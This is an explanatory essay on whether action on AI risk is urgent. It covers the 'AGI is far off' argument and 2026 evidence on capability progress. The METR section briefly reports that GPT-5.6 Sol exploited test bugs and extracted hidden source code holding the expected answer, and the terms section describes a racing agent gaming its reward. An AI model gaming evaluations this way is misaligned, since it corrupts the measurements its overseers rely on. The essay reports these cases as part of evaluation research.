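# Is action on AI risk urgent if general intelligence has not been shown to be near?

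## The argument that AI risk can wait, and the reply to it

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do about as well as people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Several companies are trying to build it. Since the middle of the twentieth century, some computer scientists, including Alan Turing, have warned that people could lose control of such machines, and some researchers now think this could lead to human extinction. Many of those who set the warning aside have not disputed it but have argued that the danger can wait because AI has made no impressive progress toward general intelligence. The usual reply is that a great many people are working toward general intelligence and that computing power keeps growing.

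In 2015 most specialists would have agreed with the statement about progress. But in 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord wrote in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that it was already debatable whether AGI had arrived.

### Terms

Authors define AGI differently. The White House's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defined it as a system at least as advanced as a person "across the full range of cognitive tasks", and contrasted it with narrow AI, which handles a single application such as translation or a strategy game. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, mostly avoids the term and writes "human-level AI", partly because the vaguer phrase makes people ask "human-level at what?" Ord thinks the term is still useful. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see it plainly from the valley and prepare for it, and they start to argue about whether they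 are inside it only once the mist thickens around them.

In Ord's picture, superintelligence is above the cloud. This is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. People usually imagine reaching it by automating AI research. Once AI systems can do that research, they can help design better systems, which can then design even better ones.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers and users intend. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, gives an example of alignment failing. Developers trained an agent to play a racing game by rewarding it for points, assuming this would lead it to win the race. The agent instead learned to drive in circles collecting points and never finished. This was harmless in a game, but the concern is that the same kind of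 mistake could occur in a system more capable than the people trying to correct it.

Timelines are estimates of when AGI, or AI with effects on a similar scale, will arrive. A careful timeline is a spread of probabilities over many years. When forecasters give a single date, they usually mean the year by which they think there is a 50% chance it will have arrived.

### Urgency and importance

The importance of a problem is how much is at stake, and its urgency is how much people lose by acting later instead of now. Suppose a homeowner knows that the roof will need replacing in fifteen years, at a cost of $15,000. The homeowner's parking meter also runs out in ten minutes, and the fine after that is $40. The roof is much more important, but the meter is the urgent one, because waiting an hour to deal with it costs $40, while waiting an hour to deal with the roof costs nothing.

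A problem's urgency depends on how much time is left compared with how long preparation takes, so a distant problem can still be urgent. If the homeowner can save only $1,000 a year, the saving has to start this year, and every year of delay leaves the fund another $1,000 short.

### The three premises

The case for waiting runs as follows. "Safety work" in it covers research, policy and institution-building meant to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI.

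1. AI has shown no impressive progress toward general intelligence.
2. If AI has shown no such progress, general intelligence is far off.
3. If general intelligence is far off, postponing safety work costs little.

Therefore AI risk is not urgent.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts all three premises has to accept the conclusion. The first two premises imply that general intelligence is far off. Together with the third, they imply that postponing safety work does little harm, which is what "not urgent" means. A critic therefore has to find a false premise.

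None of the premises is about how bad the outcome might be. A person could put the chance of extinction from AGI at one in three and still accept all of them. People who argue that superintelligence is impossible or would be harmless are making a different argument, that the problem is not important.

Someone who replies by pointing to the number of people working on AI and the growth of computing power grants the first premise, at least for the sake of discussion. They argue that visible results are only one kind of evidence about dates. A field can have little to show and still be close to success if enough capable people are trying and one of their main inputs keeps getting cheaper. If that is right, the lack of impressive results so far does not show that general intelligence is far off, and the second premise fails.

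The reply does not challenge the third premise. Two people can disagree about whether effort and computing power bring AGI closer and still agree that safety work could wait if AGI were a century away. Showing that a premise is false removes the argument's support for its conclusion but does not show that the conclusion is false. To show that AI risk is urgent, the person replying would also have to argue either that AGI has a fair chance of arriving soon or that preparation takes so long that it must start now even if AGI is far off.

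In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that preparation could take a long time. He imagined that astronomers had found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take. This objection to the third premise holds even if AGI is fifty years off. An asteroid is a favorable example for early work, though, because engineers know roughly what one is and what deflecting it would involve, whereas in 2019 nobody knew what sort of program an AGI would turn out to be.

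### Who has held the argument

The best-known analogy for the argument comes from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People may colonise Mars hundreds of years from now, he said, and crowding and pollution may then kill many of them, but it is "just not productive to work on that right now". In a written answer to the same question, *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he added that "we haven't even landed on the planet yet".

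Ng's comparison contains all three premises: nobody has landed on Mars yet, the danger is hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away, and working on it today is no use. He supported the last premise by saying that the danger was so remote that he did not know how to work on it productively. That is a claim about what early work can achieve, and it could be true even if delay turned out to be harmful.

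The interviewer put the computing half of the reply to Ng, asking him to project Moore's law, the long-running trend toward more powerful chips, forward by forty years. Ng answered that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". He cited the English-Chinese machine translation systems of the day, which had processed nearly all the parallel text in existence, more than any person could read in a lifetime, and still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. If human-level AI needs a new idea, faster chips would not obviously supply it, and much of the disagreement about the second premise still concerns this point.

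Russell later replied to Ng by pointing to the effort going into AI. Ng's Mars comparison is persuasive partly because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas governments and companies already spend enormous sums on making AI more capable. Russell preferred to compare AI development to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they arrived.

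At a San Francisco conference in March 2016, Ng said that robots might one day be intelligent enough to worry about, and that he had no objection to committees on the subject as long as he did not have to sit on one (Fortune, 2016). But he wrote in the Mars answer that fear of killer AI was already leading policy makers to misallocate resources.

Later that year two official bodies took similar positions. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford project that convenes a panel every few years to assess the field. Its first panel, of 17 experts, reported in September 2016 on how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030. According to the summary in AI100 (2016), the panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". AI100's *Overview* reported that none of the approaches the panel considered pointed to an existing "general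 purpose" AI, and that each application took years of separate work. In *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*, Barbara Grosz and Peter Stone (2018), who chaired the project's standing committee and the panel respectively, wrote that general-purpose AI "remains science fiction". They explained that people see a program help to drive a car and suppose it should soon be able to fold the laundry, but the two jobs need very different algorithms.

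The three premises can support the claim that the risk is not imminent. Elsewhere in the overview, the panel went further and wrote that superhuman robots were not on the horizon "or probably even possible". That claim denies the risk outright, and Russell complained that the panel had given no argument or evidence to support it.

A committee of the National Science and Technology Council gave the fullest early version of the argument in a White House report of October 2016. It wrote that attempts to widen narrow AI into General AI had made "little headway over many decades". It expected that General AI would not arrive "for at least decades", and so long-term concerns about it should have "little impact on current policy". The committee also argued that little would be lost by waiting, because the right policies for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not the fears were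 justified, since the best preparation for remote dangers was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems. It did recommend some investment in longer-term research.

The committee was more confident about when AGI would arrive than its own evidence justified. A footnote gives expert estimates ranging from 2030, which was then only fourteen years away, to centuries later.

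Barack Obama gave another reason for waiting in a *Wired* interview, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, quotes in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). Obama thought it prudent to watch for benchmarks that would show general intelligence developing. If the signs built up over three or five decades, later generations could "see it coming and figure it out". In this version, the third premise depends on a long, clear warning. If the signs came late, or if people disagreed about what they meant, later generations would have much less time than Obama supposed.

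The dispute in those years was only partly about dates. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and had sat on the AI100 panel, surveyed AI researchers in 2016 and found that 67.5 percent expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years. Etzioni called this "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that the experts saw no threat. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected that Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. They added that, by Etzioni's logic, governments should also ignore climate change. Both sides accepted something close to the first two premises and disagreed about the third. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* had described this pattern a year earlier.

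In July 2025, nine years after the White House report, the Brookings commentary reached nearly the same conclusion. It describes existential risk as real and as something that AI companies must eventually face, but "not the pressing problem alarmists think it is", and it cites Ng's Mars comparison with approval. The case for the first premise had changed, however, from the claim that nothing general existed to the claim that systems with a wide range of abilities were improving too slowly and by the wrong method. As evidence, the commentary cites shrinking returns from larger training runs and a survey in which 76 percent of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. It also holds that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician,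 and infers that there is "plenty of time" to solve alignment. That last piece of evidence is out of date, since by late 2026 agents were doing a growing share of the research at the leading companies.

### How the two camps have moved

The meaning of "far off" has also changed, as Toner described in "'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short", an April 2025 essay in her newsletter, *Rising Tide*. She recalls that before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people with short timelines thought there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within 10 or 20 years. They thought it made sense to start preparing, because it might take years or decades to do safety research, reach international agreement on which systems were too dangerous to build, and improve security at the companies so that adversaries could not steal their models. People with long timelines answered that there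 was no sign of such AI arriving in the next 30 years or so, and that attention should go to bias, surveillance and poor working conditions. The burden of proof was on people with short timelines. One post from 2016 took 8,500 words to defend the claim that advanced AI had a better than 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036.

Toner thinks that disagreement was reasonable, whoever was right. Both camps' estimates have since changed a lot. Ord, who builds on her essay, uses Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as today's example of short timelines. In early 2025 Amodei expected AI comparable to a country of highly intelligent people "almost certainly no later than 2030". Ord's example of long timelines is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose middle estimate for the full automation of remote work is 2045. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average expected wait for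 AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years.

These are opinions from a fairly small circle. One reader of Toner's essay replied that someone had recently asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon do their jobs, and they laughed. The reader suggested that the physicists may have known little about the latest models, or that people in technology may know little about physics and underrate how hard the work is.

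Even so, the shift matters for anyone who still thinks the problem can wait. People once gave the alarming estimate of 10 to 20 years as a reason to start at once, and it is now the cautious estimate. A sceptic who holds it cannot simply adopt the conclusion that Ng drew from an estimate of hundreds of years, or Etzioni from one of more than 25. The third premise now has to hold for a much shorter delay, and fifteen years may or may not be enough to found a research field, train people in it and get governments to agree.

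The first premise described the field at a particular date, and some of the people who accepted it said what would change their minds. At the workshops before the White House report, officials asked researchers how a government could tell that General AI was approaching. Some named success at broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot that could do the whole range of routine housecleaning as well as a person. Others would look for a single method that could do jobs that had previously needed several, or for progress on specific problems such as transfer learning, where a system applies what it learned in one task to many new ones. Anyone who found the argument convincing in 2016 can compare present systems with those answers, and has to reassess the argument as new results come in.

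## Measured progress toward general intelligence

The researchers the White House consulted in 2016 named different signs to watch for, partly because "progress toward general intelligence" can mean several things. A system can become more skilled at one task, become able to do many kinds of task, complete longer pieces of work without help, or learn to do something its makers never prepared it for. Pocket calculators have been better than people at arithmetic for half a century without gaining any of the other abilities. A new office worker may not be outstanding at anything, but can write a letter, read a chart, spend two weeks on a report and learn the company's accounting software.

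AGI needs all of these abilities, because human intellectual work includes long projects and unfamiliar ones. A good result on a test of one ability is evidence of general progress only to the extent that systems with that ability tend to have the others.

### Chess and Go

People once expected a program that was good at chess to be good at nearly everything else. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat every human player would have to be generally intelligent, and might prefer talking about poetry to playing chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could not play checkers or discuss poetry. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with rules that its engineers had tuned for chess with the help of grandmasters.

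Go has far too many possible positions for Deep Blue's approach. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, it relied on neural networks that had learned from human games and from playing against themselves. This method was more general than Deep Blue's, but the program could still play only Go. The next year, DeepMind's AlphaZero used a single learning method to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. That resembles one of the signs the White House heard about, a single method doing jobs that had previously needed several. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the three games have a lot in common. Their rules never change, both players can see the whole board, and every game ends with a clear result, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from the results. Little office or scientific work is like that,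 so people who were unimpressed by these victories in 2016 had good reason to be.

### One model, many subjects

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a different case because one trained model does many jobs, such as translating, writing software and answering questions about chemistry. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, reported rising scores during that year. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from experts in over 100 fields, the leading systems rose from about 5 percent to about 25 percent. On FrontierMath, whose problems take experts hours or days, they rose from about 10 percent to about 25 percent. On a set of PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, they rose from about 75 percent to 85 percent.

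Those scores are now out of date. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it released in September 2026, reports a score of 98 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of the benchmark. The model also scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer through its screen. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 percent and took nearly twice as long per task.

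A sceptic can accept all this and still point out that exam questions are short. Someone who can answer hard questions in many subjects may be unable to finish a project, and until recently this was largely true of language models.

### How METR measures the length of a task

The best-known measure of AI performance on longer tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed describing a model by its time horizon, the length of task it completes at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, so the time horizon measures how difficult a task the model can complete.

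METR tests AI models on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that take a person anywhere from a few seconds to many hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and gives them the same instructions as the AI. It takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate the average. It then runs the model on every task, currently six times each, and records the successes.

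Models nearly always succeed at the shortest tasks and usually fail at the longest. METR therefore fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve running from near-certain success to near-certain failure, to the results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* specifies that the horizontal axis is the logarithm of the human time, so going from one minute to two counts as the same step as going from one hour to two. The curve can be written as

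p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls off. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half, whatever the value of b. Finding the horizon therefore means finding where the curve crosses 50 percent.

The same curve gives the horizon at other success rates. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons, so b is about 0.86. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed at about 80% of twelve-minute tasks and about 20% of five-hour tasks.

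The result measures the length of tasks by how long they take a person, though people often misread it as how long an AI can work alone. An AI agent is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. METR's idea of a long task is something like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

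When a model has a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length, much of its apparent unreliability comes from a stable difference between tasks it can do and tasks it cannot. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes the model's own horizon. GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of these tasks, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

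### From thirty seconds to a working week

The figures below show how the 50% horizon has changed since 2022. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the figures up to February 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the last figure, from METR's update of November 20, 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
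| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon doubled about twelve times in roughly four years, or about once every four months. The pace has not been steady. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it found a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023, and 89 days for those since 2024. In the November update, the doubling time is about 3.6 months. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows a little more than threefold in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold.

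It is uncertain how much of this speed-up is real. METR's older set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, so changing some of the tasks shortened it by a fifth. Epoch AI looked for acceleration across several measures and found it in three, which it noted concentrate on programming and mathematics. In both subjects, a computer can check answers. This matters for training as well as testing, because companies now improve models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and so needs a way to tell which attempts succeeded.

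The 80% horizon has followed a similar trend to the 50% horizon, at a much lower level. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, it rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026 whose 50% horizon was at least sixteen hours. An employer who needs work to be right four times in five should use the 80% horizon. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

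### Weaknesses of the time horizon

The figures for recent models are very imprecise. Of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 collection, 31 were long enough to take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Its 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she did not take the 12-hour figure literally for these reasons.

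By early 2026, METR also had few tasks left that were hard enough to test the model. It can locate the point where success falls to one half only if its collection includes enough tasks beyond that point. With so few, the results began to depend on details of the statistics. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and changed those of older models less. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

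Cheating also made the measurement less reliable. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had run in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts, but the cheating hardly suggests that the model lacked ability.

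Other critics object to the tasks themselves. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that they are unrealistic and that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. He draws on a list in the original paper, which notes that a computer scores every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that a graph of software tasks does not show whether a model could watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly.

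METR accepts much of this. It compares its times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, because the people it hires have never seen the project before. An employee who knows the code would often finish sooner, so a model with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do what that employee does in a day. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, though they were growing about as fast. Tesla's self-driving system was improving much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. Progress was not clearly slower than exponential in any of the domains. These results are a reason to distrust any single figure for the length of task that AI can manage, but they are also evidence that the growth is not limited to programming.

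### Work that a computer cannot mark

In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tried to address the shortage of long tasks and the narrowness of the old ones. METR added much longer tasks, though most of the human completion times for these are estimates. It also added some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff decided whether the designs would be useful in their own research. They found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

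Models made some progress even here. METR rated designs from the previous year's models "clearly below the bar", while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". But there are few tasks of this kind, and two results a year apart are too few to show a trend. Matt Putz, one of the contributors, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

An earlier METR experiment measured how well AI models do open-ended research. It used a contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since 2024, they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version of the training process and up to $10,000 each to improve it. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made it about 1 and 1.5 percent faster. METR estimated, with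 wide uncertainty, that people spend about $2,500 for each percent, so the two models were comparable to human contributors on small budgets but fell behind as budgets grew. The two oldest models tested, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, made no improvement that held up when checked. The project's maintainer thought about 70 percent of the AI-generated ideas were usable in principle, though many were not very original. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after this test.

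Companies have also begun to publish how well agents do on their own employees' tasks. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

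A success rate just under one half on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours on this work, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks. Naam found a similar gap at 80% success. He calculated that the horizon for real work was about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, while estimates that extend METR's trend to current models were 41 and 33 times higher. Some of the gap comes from how people set and time the tasks. Employees sometimes give an agent a vague or impossible task, which Naam tried to allow for at OpenAI, and an expert who knows the system may need only a tenth of the time that METR's contractors need. Naam thinks these differences don't explain the whole gap, and that agents are also improving more slowly at real work than the trend predicts.

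These criticisms make the current time horizon uncertain by a factor of ten or more, but they have little effect on its long-run direction. Even if GPT-6 Astra's horizon were divided by 41, Naam's larger factor, and GPT-3.5's were left unchanged, the horizon would still have grown from 30 seconds to about an hour.

### Open problems in mathematics and physics

Mathematics offers a check on these measurements, because people set the problems for their own reasons and nobody knew the answers to many of them. In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students, a gold-medal score. A year earlier, DeepMind's specialised systems had reached a silver-medal score, but people had first translated the problems into a formal language, and some solutions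 had taken days. The 2025 models read the problems in ordinary English and finished within the contestants' time limit. They therefore worked more independently than the earlier systems, on problems that talented teenagers can solve in a few hours.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions to or progress on 372 research problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. People therefore chose the problems but gave very little help in solving them. The model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven of these problems, which mathematicians had left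 open.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November involved more human guidance. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of steering the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *AI #196*, an issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

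This is much stronger evidence about the depth and length of work the model can do than about its independence. The project was far longer than anything in METR's collection, and no human mathematician had managed it in more than 160 years. But an expert picked the problem and pointed the model in a direction, and it is hard to say how far the model would have got without that help.

Mathematics might still be a special case, like chess, because proofs can be checked. Theoretical physics is a modest test of that. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations, so that the model could not have seen the answers in training. It got 49 final answers right at an average cost of under $3 each. A typical problem would take a world expert a day or less. Graders first marked several correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors.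 The result extends the evidence to another subject, but the questions were well defined and had definite answers, so the test did not measure whether the model could decide which calculations were worth doing.

### Where the same models do badly

FrontierCode 2.0, a test from the coding company Cognition, grades AI-written code changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Maintainers care whether the code runs, fits the rest of the project, and is readable to others. The best score in Anthropic's November 2026 comparison was 49.1 percent, for its own Claude Fable 5.2, though a model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis might be expected to do better.

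Models also differ greatly in how often they guess instead of declining to answer. The firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions, by counting how often a model guesses when it cannot give the correct answer. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, guessed on 59 percent of such questions and Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon guessed on only 11 percent and its Gemini 4 Argon on 4 percent, so the higher rates are not unavoidable in language models.

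In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz describes a further weakness, writing that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. He says most user feedback has been negative. This is one commentator's reading of many people's impressions, but it fits METR's results, in which models did well when somebody else had specified the task completely.

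This unevenness makes it hard to place AI and people on a single scale. A person who can do research in theoretical physics can nearly always follow a vague instruction from a colleague. Human abilities like these are correlated so dependably that employers use one as evidence of another, but the correlation does not hold for these models. A spectacular proof or a silly mistake is therefore weaker evidence of a model's everyday competence or its limits than it would be of a person's.

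### Learning something new

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that tests of intelligence should measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than how skilled it already is. With enough practice or training data, a system can become skilled at one task without being able to learn the next one. Chollet also built ARC, a set of visual puzzles that each follow a rule the solver has to work out from a few examples.

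The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover by trial what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent. Chollet designed the series to expose what language models lacked, and many sceptics relied on it, so this result is harder to dismiss than another high exam mark. However, the games are small environments with definite goals, and all the learning takes place within a session.

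Neither METR's tasks nor the ARC games show whether an AI can learn on the job. An employee becomes more useful over months by learning about the customers, the code and which colleague to ask. METR's tasks cannot detect this kind of learning because they are self-contained and assume no background. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) asked whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project, either with the usual feedback from a manager or with none. It answered that there was no right answer, because none of its tasks involved going back and forth with a human. As for the ARC games, a system could learn each new game quickly and still retain nothing about its employer from one week to the next.

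### The first premise in 2026

The first premise, as people worded it in 2015 and 2016, was that AI had shown no impressive progress toward general intelligence. That is false in 2026. Defenders of the premise could discount chess and Go programs because each did only one thing. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a single system, achieved the working-week horizon, the physics calculations and the scores on FrontierMath, OSWorld and ARC-AGI-3. That meets the single-method test that researchers proposed to the White House, and the ARC result largely meets another of their tests, transfer learning. Someone may still argue that the present method will stop short of AGI, but that is a claim about where the progress will lead, and it needs separate support.

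Several narrower versions of the premise could still be true. The best supported is that AI has not shown good judgment in work that nobody can check automatically, such as choosing a research question or designing a useful experiment. Models score below people on the few tests of such judgment, and those tests are too new to show how fast the gap is shrinking. METR's staff could refute this version by adopting tests that a model had designed.

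The claim that AI has not been shown to do most ordinary jobs reliably is also still defensible. The evidence is OpenAI's figure of 46 percent on tasks that take a few hours, and the code that maintainers would reject. This claim is getting weaker, though, because the figure was 23 percent seven months earlier.

There is little evidence either way on whether machines can learn over months, so a sceptic who relies on this point is relying mostly on the absence of a test. The results from mathematics and software also don't bear on the housecleaning robot that some researchers described to the White House. However, the definition of AGI concerns intellectual tasks, so a machine could meet it without being able to clean a house.

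## The case that current AI is not on the way to general intelligence

A model can have broad abilities even if the method behind it will never lead to general intelligence. Several prominent researchers think the method behind today's systems will fall short of AGI, or will take much longer to reach it than AI companies expect. They disagree about what is missing, and therefore about what result would prove them wrong.

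### Imitation and scale

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks are not enough on their own. In *The Grand AGI Delusion*, he summarizes his October 2025 keynote at the Royal Society in London, in which he argued that AGI is not close and that people are making a huge mistake by reshaping the world as though it were.

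According to R&D World, Marcus told the audience that language models are "deeply flawed imitators". They learn by predicting the next piece of text in a vast amount of human writing, and people credit them with understanding because the results are fluent. Imitation works best close to the training examples, and Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks go wrong on problems further from them. He gave examples of models that could not label the parts of an elephant or that drew five hands when asked for three.

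The Tower of Hanoi is a clearer example. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A person who has grasped the method can apply it to a stack of any height. In 2025 researchers at Apple found that language models could solve the puzzle with a few discs but failed with more. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, describes a follow-up at Tufts University using models that control robots. With three blocks, the better of two models succeeded 34 percent of the time, and with four blocks both failed. A hybrid system, which used a neural network to recognize patterns and a conventional planning program to choose the moves, succeeded 95 percent of the time with three blocks and 78 percent with four, a version it had not been trained on.

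These experiments are good evidence that some networks learn a procedure only for the sizes they were trained on. They are weaker evidence about the leading models of late 2026, which can write and run a short program that solves the puzzle at any height.

Marcus also criticizes scaling, the practice of improving models by training larger ones on more data with more computing power. Performance has risen so smoothly with scale that researchers call the pattern a scaling law. Marcus replies that scaling laws are only observations, like Moore's law, and that Moore's law stopped holding. He took Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, both released in 2025, as signs that the trend was already weakening.

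No known principle guarantees the trend, as he says, but Moore's law held for decades without one, and progress in AI did not slow after his talk. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a review of the evidence by the podcast host Rob Wiblin, cites an Epoch AI index that combines 40 benchmarks. The index rose steadily from 2022 to 2024 and has risen two to three times faster since September 2024. GPT-5 disappointed the public but was on the existing trend.

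The acceleration began with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so size alone does not explain it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview is a better test of size, since it was rumoured to be about five times as large as the company's previous models. On Anthropic's own version of the index, it brought six months of progress in three months, and then the old rate seemed to return. This pattern is consistent with a larger model giving a single jump, though Wiblin warns that it is based on very few data points.

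In November 2026 Marcus also accused AI companies of no longer relying on scaling alone and refusing to admit it. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) explains the basis for his accusation. An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the conventional software that executes the model's commands and controls what information it receives. In March, Anthropic accidentally published the harness of its programming assistant, Claude Code, which contained more than 500,000 lines of code. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4 percent of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model outputs a command and the program executes it. Marcus considers this design a form of neurosymbolic AI, the combination of neural networks with explicit rules that he has long recommended.

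But the number of lines of code does not show which part does the reasoning. In the Tufts hybrid, the conventional program planned the moves, whereas in Claude Code the model decides what to do and the harness handles permissions, tools and memory. Language models can also reason well with very little help. 80,000 Hours reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry by ordinary written reasoning, without mathematical software.

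But if Marcus is right about the harness, the companies are now building something other than the standalone language models he objected to. He cannot use that objection to show that what they are building will fail.

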